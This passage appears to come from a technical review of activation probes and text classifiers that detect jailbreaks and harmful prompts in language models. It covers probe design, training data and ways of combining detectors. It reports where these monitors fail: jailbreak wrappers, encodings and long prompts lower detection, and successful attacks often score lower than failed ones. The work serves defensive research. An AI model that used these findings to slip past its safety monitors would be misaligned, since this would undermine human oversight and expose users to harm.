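Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the cost of a probe that uses every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Each activation requires one multiplication and one addition. With *L* layers and *d* activations per layer, the probe needs 2*Ld* operations per token. They assume 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000.

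A common approximation for a text classifier is two operations per parameter per token. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model with about 4 billion parameters, would therefore need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The assumed dimensions don't match the published model. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) reproduces a printout of Gemma 3 27B that lists 62 layers with 5,376 activations each. The corrected figure is 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000 operations per token. The text classifier would still need about 12,000 times as many, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion. By the same approximation, the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token, and the probe adds roughly 0.001% to that.

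Training a probe can be much more expensive than using it, because the developer needs the activations for every token of every training example. Anthropic's team found it faster to recompute them during training than to store and reload them. Kramár and colleagues loaded theirs once and kept them in memory, which worked for short prompts, but the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit. Including those prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

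### Other ways to combine tokens and layers

A mean probe gives every token the same weight. An attention probe learns which tokens matter. If **y**ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j*, the score is

*f* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (**v** · **y**ⱼ), with *a*ⱼ = exp(**q** · **y**ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(**q** · **y**ₖ).

The learned list **v** determines how harmful each token looks, and **q** determines how much that token counts toward the score. A softmax turns the **q** values into token weights. Anthropic also uses a softmax, but to weight the loss during training rather than to combine tokens into a score. Many attention probes have several pairs of **q** and **v**, called heads, and add up their scores. Kramár and colleagues also pass the activations through a small neural network before applying **q** and **v**.

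Even with learned weights, a short harmful passage can have little effect on the score of a million-token prompt. To prevent this, the Google team tried a MultiMax probe, which takes the highest-scoring token for each head, and a rolling-attention probe, which computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, some placed inside very long prompts full of computer code. The team trained all but one of the probes in the table only on shorter prompts. The last column shows a weighted average over all the team's tests that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

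| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks. The probes that use the highest score caught nearly all of them, but a long harmless prompt gives these probes many more chances to raise a false alarm. Averaging over short windows kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. The last probe did slightly better, at 22 times the training cost.

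A probe's design affected its error more than random variation in training did. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. This typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points compared with the median run. The median run of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the linear mean probe.

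Last-token probes use only the activations at the prompt's last token, instead of averaging over tokens. These activations can draw on everything before them, so they may summarise the whole prompt. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses them without learning any weights. At each layer, its detector finds the stored training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the new prompt and calculates what share of them were attacks. It then averages these shares over a range of layers and compares the result with a threshold. In three of the four settings tested, the last token worked better than an average over all tokens.

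A test on a different task gave the opposite result. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations and tested them on an unfamiliar dataset. The three probes that used every token had AUROCs between 0.737 and 0.774, while the two last-token probes had 0.687 and 0.686. The last token may work well when the prompt leads the model to gather the relevant information there, as the question in a suffix probe does.

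A probe can also learn which tokens and layers to use. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared three ways of doing this on several models. Simple pooling did worst, a single set of learned weights did better, and attention with several heads did best. The best version had an F1 score of 84.5% on ToxicChat, a test of toxic prompts, while a separate text classifier had 82.2%.

### How many examples a probe needs

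Developers often have many harmless conversations but very few confirmed examples of a new kind of attack. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested ways to train a probe in this situation. Their tasks were detecting spam emails and dishonest answers from a model, not jailbreaks.

Probes trained on one to ten positive examples did better with many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) than with as few negatives as positives. Averaged over the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes caught 9.3 percentage points more of the spam and 3.4 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

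The benefit didn't clearly carry over to new data. When the spam probes trained on one to ten positive emails were tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but reduced the share of spam caught by 3.1 percentage points.

Doubling the number of positive examples with synthetic ones from a language model improved the probes about as much as doubling it with real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many usually made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the synthetic text. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples.

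These experiments show which training methods work better when examples are scarce, but a handful of examples may not be enough for a jailbreak detector. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and a 1% false-alarm rate is ten times the rate at which Anthropic tested its probes.

The variety of training examples may matter more than their number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe for replies that could lead to injury came within a few hundredths of its best AUROC after 80 examples. A probe for whether the reply followed the user's instructions needed several times as many.

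The difference came from how well the probe generalized from one kind of example to others. When training and test conversations were of the same kind, about ten examples were enough for half the possible improvement on either task. But when trained on one kind of real conversation and tested on the other kinds, a harmfulness probe had an AUROC of only 0.75, and an instruction probe 0.59. Developers can run this check before release by training a probe on one kind of attack and testing it on the rest. They can also plan using formulas from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which were fitted on small models and predict a probe's error on a larger model from the model's size and the number of labelled examples.

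Eighty examples may bring AUROC close to its maximum but still be too few for a usable detector, since a detector with a high AUROC can perform poorly at very low false-alarm rates. Jailbreaks also come in many forms, and attackers keep inventing new ones. This may be why Anthropic's 2025 team used 70,000 prompts, rewritten in different languages, ciphers and jailbreak styles.

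## What activation probes get wrong

A probe learns whatever pattern in the activations best separates the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. That pattern may reflect the topic of a conversation, the phrasing of an attack or the source of the data, and a probe that relies on these makes mistakes when they no longer correlate with harm. A text detector can correct such a mistake only if it gets the same case right, so combining the two helps less when they share weaknesses.

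### False alarms from technical terms

Biologists and chemists use many of the same words as people trying to make weapons. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) found that a few such words could push a probe over its threshold in a harmless conversation. In one example, a novelist asked for believable names for fictional diseases, and the probe flagged the request because some of the invented names resembled real ones.

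The probe used Anthropic's 2026 training method, which gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. Anthropic had already trained on many harmless scientific conversations, so He and colleagues think the method is at fault as well as the data. Their alternative scores an exchange by the mean of its *K* highest windows:

*z* = (1/*K*) Σ *z̄*ₜ, summed over the *K* highest windows.

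They use *K* = 8. To fit the training labels, a harmful exchange needs eight high windows, and a harmless one needs even its eight highest windows to be low. They also add a penalty for uneven scores:

*L* = ℓ(*z*) + λ(1 − *y*)*V*.

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and *V* is the variance of the window scores, with more weight on the higher ones. The constant λ is 0.01. The factor (1 − *y*) limits the penalty to harmless exchanges, because a harmful exchange may contain harmful passages that are far apart.

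Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight high windows are not eight separate pieces of evidence. If one token has a logit of 62 and all the others have −2, the 16 windows containing that token each have a mean of 2. The penalty discourages such spikes, but the rule can't prevent them from causing a false alarm.

The new method still did better than the old one on two test sets about biological weapons. With Llama 3.1 8B as the protected model, average AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.982. AUROC measured only over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, rose much more, from 0.654 to 0.822. The paper also reports that the new method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it is unclear whether this means per cent or percentage points.

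Google's rolling-attention probe design scored 0.934 on the logarithmic measure when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 0.196 on a second test set where they were conversations about biology. The new method scored 0.960 and 0.683. The large drop in the rolling-attention probe's score suggests that it had mostly learned to recognise biology, although the harmful examples also differed between the sets.

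He and colleagues tested whether a text detector has the same problem. They generated 448 clearly harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, each containing one of 64 terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this test, and the new method beat the old one by only 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3. The AUROC of a text classifier fine-tuned from the protected model fell by a similar amount, so pairing it with the probe would probably not remove many of these false alarms. A text detector with different training data might help more, since this one may have learned the same associations from its data.

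Most of the probes also flagged strategy questions about a video game in which players spread a disease. The new method still performed poorly on long expert conversations, where technical terms appear throughout and high scores are no longer isolated.

### Requests that the last token misses

A last-token probe can also give a low score to a prompt that contains an obviously harmful request. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes modelled on SafeSwitch. In that system, a probe checks the prompt and, if it detects harm, activates a component that steers the model towards refusing. If the probe misses the request, that component never runs.

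Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts. He tested them on new harmful requests, alone and inside published jailbreak templates. The last row gives false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests caught inside jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
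| False alarms on XSTest | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but raise false-alarm rates that are already very high. A larger probe didn't reliably help either. The probes first reduce the activations to 64 numbers, and increasing this to 1,024 raised the detection rate to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo.

Next, Doda applied the same probes at every token of the prompt. He could locate the original request within the template in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and in all 279 the probe gave a high score somewhere in that request. He concludes that evidence of harm was present earlier but had faded by the last token. However, when he took the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probes flagged every jailbreak and also every XSTest prompt. So a high score in the middle of a prompt is weak evidence that the probe had detected anything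 harmful.

His repair uses the whole sequence of activations. He fitted two hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. The score for a new prompt with *T* tokens is

*s* = (1/*T*) [log p(activations | harmful) − log p(activations | harmless)].

LLaDA-Guard makes the same kind of comparison with text. On the three models, the sequence score caught 97.0% to 98.1% of the jailbreaks, including 652 of the 696 that the last-token probes had missed. It flagged 6.0% to 15.0% of XSTest prompts. But the test didn't include harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the sequence score may partly be detecting the templates.

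Doda did not test a text detector. A guard model also classifies text after the last token, but its training can change the whole model so that the relevant information reaches that token. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Llama Guard still did far worse on jailbreaks than on openly harmful requests. The two groups contained different requests, but the gap suggests that text detectors also have trouble with harmful requests inside other text.

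### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues ran probes and text classifiers on the same data, so their results show whether both kinds of detector perform worse when the data changes. Each text classifier was a Gemini model instructed to identify requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares three of them with the rolling-attention probe the team selected for further tests.

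| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% |
| Short prompts with published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Short everyday prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
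| Very long everyday prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 14.8% |

The team trained this probe only on short prompts and conversations, but it missed fewer of the long attacks than any of the text classifiers. Mean and attention probes do badly on long prompts, but text classifiers can too. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three classifiers, missed more than half of the attacks, which matters to developers who choose a small text detector to save money.

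The probe did worse on multi-turn conversations, even though its training data included some. The attacks began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious later, while the harmless conversations covered similar topics without becoming malicious. A linear probe with a running average missed 5.4% of the attacks but flagged 75.4% of the harmless conversations. The text classifiers also made many mistakes on these conversations. We can't tell from the separate error rates how often a text classifier would have caught an attack that the probe missed.

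### Data from unfamiliar sources

Researchers often combine several datasets and test a probe on prompts held out from each one. The probe can then do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For instance, if every email in the training data is harmless, the probe can learn that emails are harmless. *When Benchmarks Lie* measured this effect with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones.

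A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. On three other models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. Results varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and flagged 17.4% of a set of ordinary business emails. On one dataset of attacks against software agents, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

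A separate classifier, using the same activations as the Llama probe, identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. The researchers removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, but the probe's average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only about 0.02 points, so those 16 dataset-identifying directions also seem to have contained information about harm. None of the seven standard remedies the researchers tested closed the gap.

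The study also ran text detectors on these datasets. The probe results below come from the held-out tests at a high threshold. The last column shows the results when Llama 3.1 8B, the model that supplied the activations, classified the prompts itself.

| | Probe | Llama Guard | PromptGuard 2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught | 59.5% | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
| Openly harmful requests caught | 64.7% | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% |
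| Instructions hidden in documents caught | 53.1% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to extract secrets caught | 68.7% | 15.2% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
| False alarms | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

On jailbreaks, the probe had no clear advantage over PromptGuard 2 or Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B caught the same share from the text alone, with slightly more false alarms. PromptGuard 2 caught fewer, but with about a ninth as many false alarms. The paper also compares the detectors at equal false-alarm rates, and its summary claims a lead for the probe on hidden instructions and attacks on agents, not on jailbreaks. Llama's results as a judge also depend on the wording of its instructions. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden instructions, with false-alarm rates of 1.4% to 18.9%.

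These results show that text detectors can also do badly on unfamiliar data, but not whether their performance drops as much as a probe's. Measuring this would require training a text classifier on the same datasets as the probe, holding out one dataset at a time. The text detectors here came ready-made, and their developers may have trained them on some of the test data.

A change in the data can also make a threshold unsuitable. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector that uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. The detector inserts three learned vectors near the start of the prompt, measures how much weight the last token gives them, and converts the measurements into a harmfulness score. Its AUROC was 0.985 on prompts like those in training, but 0.850 on WildJailbreak, the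 collection of jailbreak-style prompts.

The threshold worked much less well. Luo and colleagues set it to give a chosen false-alarm rate on familiar harmless prompts, and the detector then caught only 3% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. The best threshold for the same false-alarm rate on WildJailbreak itself would have caught 25%. Text detectors probably have this problem too, since Llama Guard's false-alarm rate also varies widely between sets of harmless prompts.

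Encoded text is very different from ordinary text, and a badly designed test can hide how this affects a detector. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, their detector had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. But a simple statistic based on the mix of characters scored almost 1, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the encoding. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, their detector's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

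He et al. found that a probe's performance on encoded text depends on whether the protected model understands the encoding. Before the model learned an encoding, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.67 across several probes and encodings. After fine-tuning taught the model to read it, the same probes scored between 0.96 and 0.99 without retraining. A text detector that can't read an encoding would probably fail even when the protected model understands it, so a probe could have an advantage here. Neither experiment tested this by giving the encoded prompts to a guard model.

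### Probes that classify only the prompt

Many probes produce their score before the protected model begins its reply, so the score can't change if the reply turns out to be harmful. Kramár and colleagues study only probes of this kind and leave probes on replies to future work. Chat services usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

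The reply also depends on the model. Luo and colleagues gave three models the same 100 harmful prompts, written as jailbreaks. Llama Guard classified 27 of Llama 3.1 8B's replies as harmful, 70 of Mistral's and 10 of Qwen's. A text filter that receives only the prompt has no information about these differences unless its developer trains it on the protected model's replies.

A probe may have that information, because the activations come from the model that will write the reply. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same activations, but with labels for whether Llama's reply was harmful. It predicted harmful replies with an AUROC of 0.930. AUROC fell to 0.875 on types of jailbreak absent from its training data, and to 0.725 on WildJailbreak, where a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.651. The activations at the end of the prompt therefore contained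 a good deal of information about the coming reply, though much less on the harder WildJailbreak test.

A detector that also checks the reply doesn't need to make this prediction. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's moderation service flagged many replies after letting the disguised requests through. Anthropic's probe also scores each token of the reply, so it can flag an exchange whose prompt looked harmless.

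### What a probe detects

Some internal signals seem to depend mainly on the form of a prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tested a score that requires almost no training. They take the activations from a layer partway through the model and apply the model's final step to them, which gives a probability for every possible next token. They then calculate the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is:

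*H* = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where *v* runs over all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The score is the share of steps from one token to the next at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

Nikolenko and colleagues compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary harmless prompts. The mean AUROC was 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen, and 0.759 on Gemma. They then replaced the harmless prompts with ones from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style. AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless look-alikes usually scored as more harmful than the real harmful requests. They conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They didn't run a text detector for comparison,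 so a simple measure of length or sentence structure might have done just as well.

Other internal signals can separate these look-alikes from harmful requests. Luo and colleagues also used the JailbreakBench harmless prompts, and their trained detector distinguished them from the benchmark's harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.936. The entropy score's failure therefore doesn't mean that a model's internal state lacks information about harm.

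Luo and colleagues also put both the harmful and harmless prompts inside jailbreak wrappers, which separates the effect of harm from the effect of style. Their reported averages imply that, on a scale from 0 to 1, wrapping lowered the scores of harmful prompts by about 0.22 and raised the scores of harmless prompts by about 0.03. The detector was clearly not flagging prompts just for looking like jailbreaks, but wrapping reduced its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

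The style of an attack may have helped Google's probe detect it. The probe missed 8.6% of plain cyberattack requests but only 2.4% after the team applied published jailbreaks to them. The linear mean probe did worse on jailbreaks, missing 13.7% of the plain requests and 70.5% of the jailbroken ones. A jailbreak's effect on detection therefore depends on the probe's design as well as on the attack.

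Doda looked for the reason in the activations themselves. His probes reduce thousands of activations to 64 numbers, so they can respond to differences between prompts along at most 64 directions. If **d** is the average difference between two groups of prompts, the share of it that a probe can use is

*E* = ‖Π**d**‖² / ‖**d**‖²,

where Π**d** is the part of **d** that lies along the probe's directions. This share was 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless training prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The probes seem to catch a jailbreak when its last-token activations still resemble those of a plain harmful request. Some of this is true by definition, though, because the probe's own scores determine which jailbreaks count as missed.

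A detector that recognises harmful requests may still miss the attacks that succeed. Wrapping the harmful prompts increased Llama's harmful answers from 5 in 100 to 27 in 100. Luo and colleagues compared the detector's scores for the 27 successful attacks and the 73 failed ones. The AUROC was 0.220, so successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, the detector blocked 31 of the failed attacks but only 4 of the successful ones.

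The detector still reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, a larger reduction than blocking prompts at random would have achieved. But its overall detection rate of 35% overstates how much it helped, because most of the attacks it caught would have failed anyway.

The most likely explanation is that the model's refusals and the detector depend on similar internal signals. When the signs of harm are strong, the model refuses and the detector gives a high score, so the attacks that succeed tend to be those with weaker signs, which the detector is also more likely to miss. This would also explain why the plain harmful prompts showed the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.128, although only five of them succeeded. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrapping weakens the signals of harm and separately affects whether the model complies.

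The reversal varied in strength. With a detector built for each model, AUROC was 0.078 on Qwen, where only 10 attacks had succeeded, and 0.470 on Mistral, which already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests. Across seven published attacks on Llama, AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.48. A second judge, Qwen3, counted only 14 of the 27 successful attacks as harmful, but AUROC was still 0.220 with its labels. Four other internal scores showed the same pattern on Llama. However, the main scores used attention weights or the model's tendency to refuse, so linear probes like those from Anthropic and Google may behave differently.

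Luo and colleagues also tested a text detector, Llama Guard. Its AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones was 0.507, which is close to chance. On 350 WildJailbreak prompts, its AUROC was 0.625, compared with 0.359 for the internal detector. These results suggest that a separate text detector is less likely than an internal one to miss the attacks that the protected model fails to refuse. But Llama Guard also labeled which attacks had succeeded, which may have inflated its own AUROC.

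## Rules for combining two detectors

A developer who runs a text detector and a probe on the same exchange has to combine two scores into one decision. The agreement rule blocks an exchange only if both detectors flag it, while the either-flags rule blocks it if at least one does. A third rule averages the two logits and compares the result with a single threshold, so a very high score from one detector can make up for a middling score from the other. A fourth accepts the detectors' verdict when they agree and otherwise sends the exchange to a stronger judge that uses more compute.

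The rule also affects how soon an alarm is raised when the detectors score a reply as the model writes it. In *ReAP* (2026), a study of alarms for robots about to fail at a task, the either-flags rule raises the alarm at the first flag and the agreement rule raises it at the second. A chat service using the agreement rule would keep sending text to the user until both detectors had flagged the reply.

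### How often both detectors are wrong

Suppose two detectors have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share *p*₁*p*₂ of exchanges. In practice, some exchanges are hard for both, so the share is usually larger. The exact figure is

P(both err) = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

φ is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, one for whether each detector made a mistake. It is 0 if the errors are independent, positive if they tend to fall on the same exchanges, and negative if they tend to fall on different ones. The formula comes from rearranging the definition of correlation, since √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the standard deviation of a variable that is "yes" with probability *p*.

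Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to jailbreak defences and point out two limits. It holds only when both detectors receive the same input. Also, φ can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal, because a detector that misses 25% of jailbreaks can't share all its misses with one that misses 20%. If *p*₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is

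φ_max = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))).

The maximum possible φ is 0.87 for two detectors with miss rates of 20% and 25%, and 0.70 for two with false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%. The same φ can therefore mean more overlap in one pair of detectors than in another.

The identity applies separately to misses and to false alarms, and φ may differ between them. For example, the earlier service has 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are jailbreaks. Its text detector misses 20% of the jailbreaks and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless exchanges. The service then adds a probe that misses 25% of the jailbreaks and raises false alarms on 2% of the harmless exchanges.

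If the detectors' errors are independent, the either-flags rule misses 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of the jailbreaks. Both detectors catch 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so the agreement rule misses 40%. Both flag 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of the harmless exchanges, so the agreement rule raises about 200 false alarms per million.

Suppose instead that φ is 0.5 for misses and 0.3 for false alarms. Then

P(both miss) = 0.05 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 13.7%,

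P(both raise a false alarm) = 0.0002 + 0.3 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.44%.

The agreement rule misses every jailbreak that at least one detector misses, which is 20 + 25 − 13.7, or about 31.

| | Missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed, correlated errors | False alarms, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector alone | 20 | 10,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
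| Probe alone | 25 | 20,000 | 25 | 20,000 |
| Agreement | 40 | 200 | 31 | 4,400 |
| Either flags | 5 | 29,800 | 14 | 25,600 |

If the two detectors' errors were independent, the agreement rule would reduce the text detector's false alarms by 98% and raise precision from 0.8% to 23%. With correlated errors, it reduces false alarms by only 56% and raises precision to 1.5%.

Correlation greatly increases shared false alarms because false alarms are rare. When both rates are low, *p*₁*p*₂ is tiny and the second term of the identity dominates. In the example, correlation multiplies shared misses by 2.7 but shared false alarms by 22. Even a φ of 0.05 would raise shared false alarms from 200 to about 900. The gain from requiring agreement therefore depends on the detectors raising false alarms on different exchanges, and a correlation that looks negligible can remove most of it.

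Overlapping errors can also help. The agreement rule works best when the detectors share misses but not false alarms, and the either-flags rule works best when they share false alarms but not misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts. The model refused 60% of the prompts under at least one safeguard, compared with 81% if the safeguards' errors had been independent. The overlap would therefore have reduced false alarms under an either-flags rule. When all seven ran together, however, the system refused 83%, because two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or its prompt and caused new refusals in combination. Detectors that only score the exchange don't interfere with each other in this way.

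A developer can use ordinary traffic to estimate how often both detectors flag the same harmless exchange, without labelling all of it, because jailbreaks are so rare that most exchanges flagged by both are harmless. Estimating how often both miss the same jailbreak requires a collection of known attacks.

### Classical results on classifier diversity

*Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) gives the standard condition for combining classifiers. A combination is more accurate than any of its members if the members are accurate (better than random guessing) and diverse (they make different errors on new data).

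Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a jailbreak detector works. If one exchange in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. A general measure of diversity between two detectors also combines misses with false alarms, even though overlap in one kind of error can help a combination rule while overlap in the other hurts it.

Researchers have also struggled to measure diversity in a useful way. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, found no generally accepted definition of diversity and compared ten measures of it. Diversity has proven links with accuracy in some special cases, but their experiments led them to doubt that these measures are useful for building real systems.

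Shipp and Kuncheva (2002) tested ten measures of diversity with ten ways of combining three classifiers. Only two measures tracked the accuracy of any combination reasonably well. One was the double-fault rate, the share of cases that two classifiers both get wrong, which is what the identity above calculates. This did not surprise Shipp and Kuncheva, because the rate is indirectly connected to the combination's accuracy. For two jailbreak detectors, it makes sense to measure the double-fault rate directly, separately on jailbreaks and harmless traffic, rather than rely on a general diversity score.

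### Comparing rules at the same false-alarm rate

The example kept each detector's threshold fixed, so the agreement rule had far fewer false alarms and the either-flags rule had far fewer misses. As with single detectors, a fair comparison requires thresholds that give both rules the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose the developer can tolerate false alarms on 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and the two detectors have independent false alarms at the same rate *f*. Under the agreement rule, *f*² = 0.001, so *f* is about 3.2%. Under the either-flags rule, 1 − (1 − *f*)² = 0.001, so *f* is about 0.05%. Each detector can therefore be much more sensitive under the agreement rule, which may make up for the attacks missed because only one detector flags them.

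How well a combining rule works depends on which jailbreaks each detector can recognise. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught in two invented cases, at a false alarm rate of 0.1% on harmless exchanges. In both cases, the two detectors' scores on harmless exchanges are independent and normally distributed. In the first case, every jailbreak raises both scores by three standard deviations on average. In the second, half the jailbreaks raise only the text detector's score, by five standard deviations, and the other half raise only the probe's score by the same amount.

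| Rule | Both scores rise by 3 | Only one score rises, by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 46% | 49% |
| Agreement | 76% | 3% |
| Either flags | 62% | 96% |
| Average of the scores | 88% | 67% |

If both detectors respond to every jailbreak, flagging an exchange only when both agree works better than flagging it when either one does, because requiring agreement allows lower thresholds, which catch many weak signals. If each detector recognises jailbreaks that leave the other's score unchanged, requiring agreement misses almost all of those jailbreaks. Evidence that text detectors and probes catch different jailbreaks is therefore an argument against requiring agreement. The best argument for requiring it is that the two detectors raise false alarms on different harmless exchanges.

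*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows how much an unequal comparison can mislead. Karne tested four guard models and three detectors that use the protected model's activations, setting each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The main test used 344 harmful requests that the protected model, Gemma 4 31B, refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more mildly.

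One of the guard models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of these requests. Under the either-flags rule, adding an activation-based detector called Latent Guard reduced this to 118, but the pair flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was lowered to flag the same share of harmless prompts, so adding Latent Guard was no better than lowering the threshold.

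*ReAP* directly compares agreement with either-flags, though for robots. One of its detectors recognises visible failures, and the other predicts failure from the action the robot is about to take. Over 150 attempts with one control model, either-flags caught 21 more of the 75 failures than agreement did, and raised false alarms on 15 more of the 75 successes. With another control model, it caught 13 more of 60 failures and raised only two more false alarms on 90 successes. The number of false alarms added per extra detection clearly varies, but the detectors kept the same thresholds under both rules, so we can't tell from this test which rule is better at an equal false-alarm rate.

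### Adding up the evidence

Both flag-based rules ignore how far a score is above or below the threshold. A rule that uses the full scores can weigh strong evidence from one detector against weak evidence from the other.

The natural unit of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio. For a score *s*, it is

λ = log p(*s* | jailbreak) − log p(*s* | harmless),

which is positive when the score is more typical of jailbreaks. If the two detectors' scores are independent among jailbreaks, and also among harmless exchanges, the ratio for both scores together is λ₁ + λ₂. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging every exchange for which this sum exceeds a threshold then catches the most jailbreaks possible at a given false-alarm rate. No other rule that uses only these two scores can do better.

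Suppose each detector flags an exchange when its log-likelihood ratio is above 3. One exchange gets 2.9 and 8, and another gets 3.1 and 3.1. The agreement rule blocks only the second, even though the first is much more likely to be a jailbreak. The log ratios add up to 10.9 for the first and 6.2 for the second, so if one in 10,000 exchanges is a jailbreak, the first has about an 84% chance of being one and the second about 5%.

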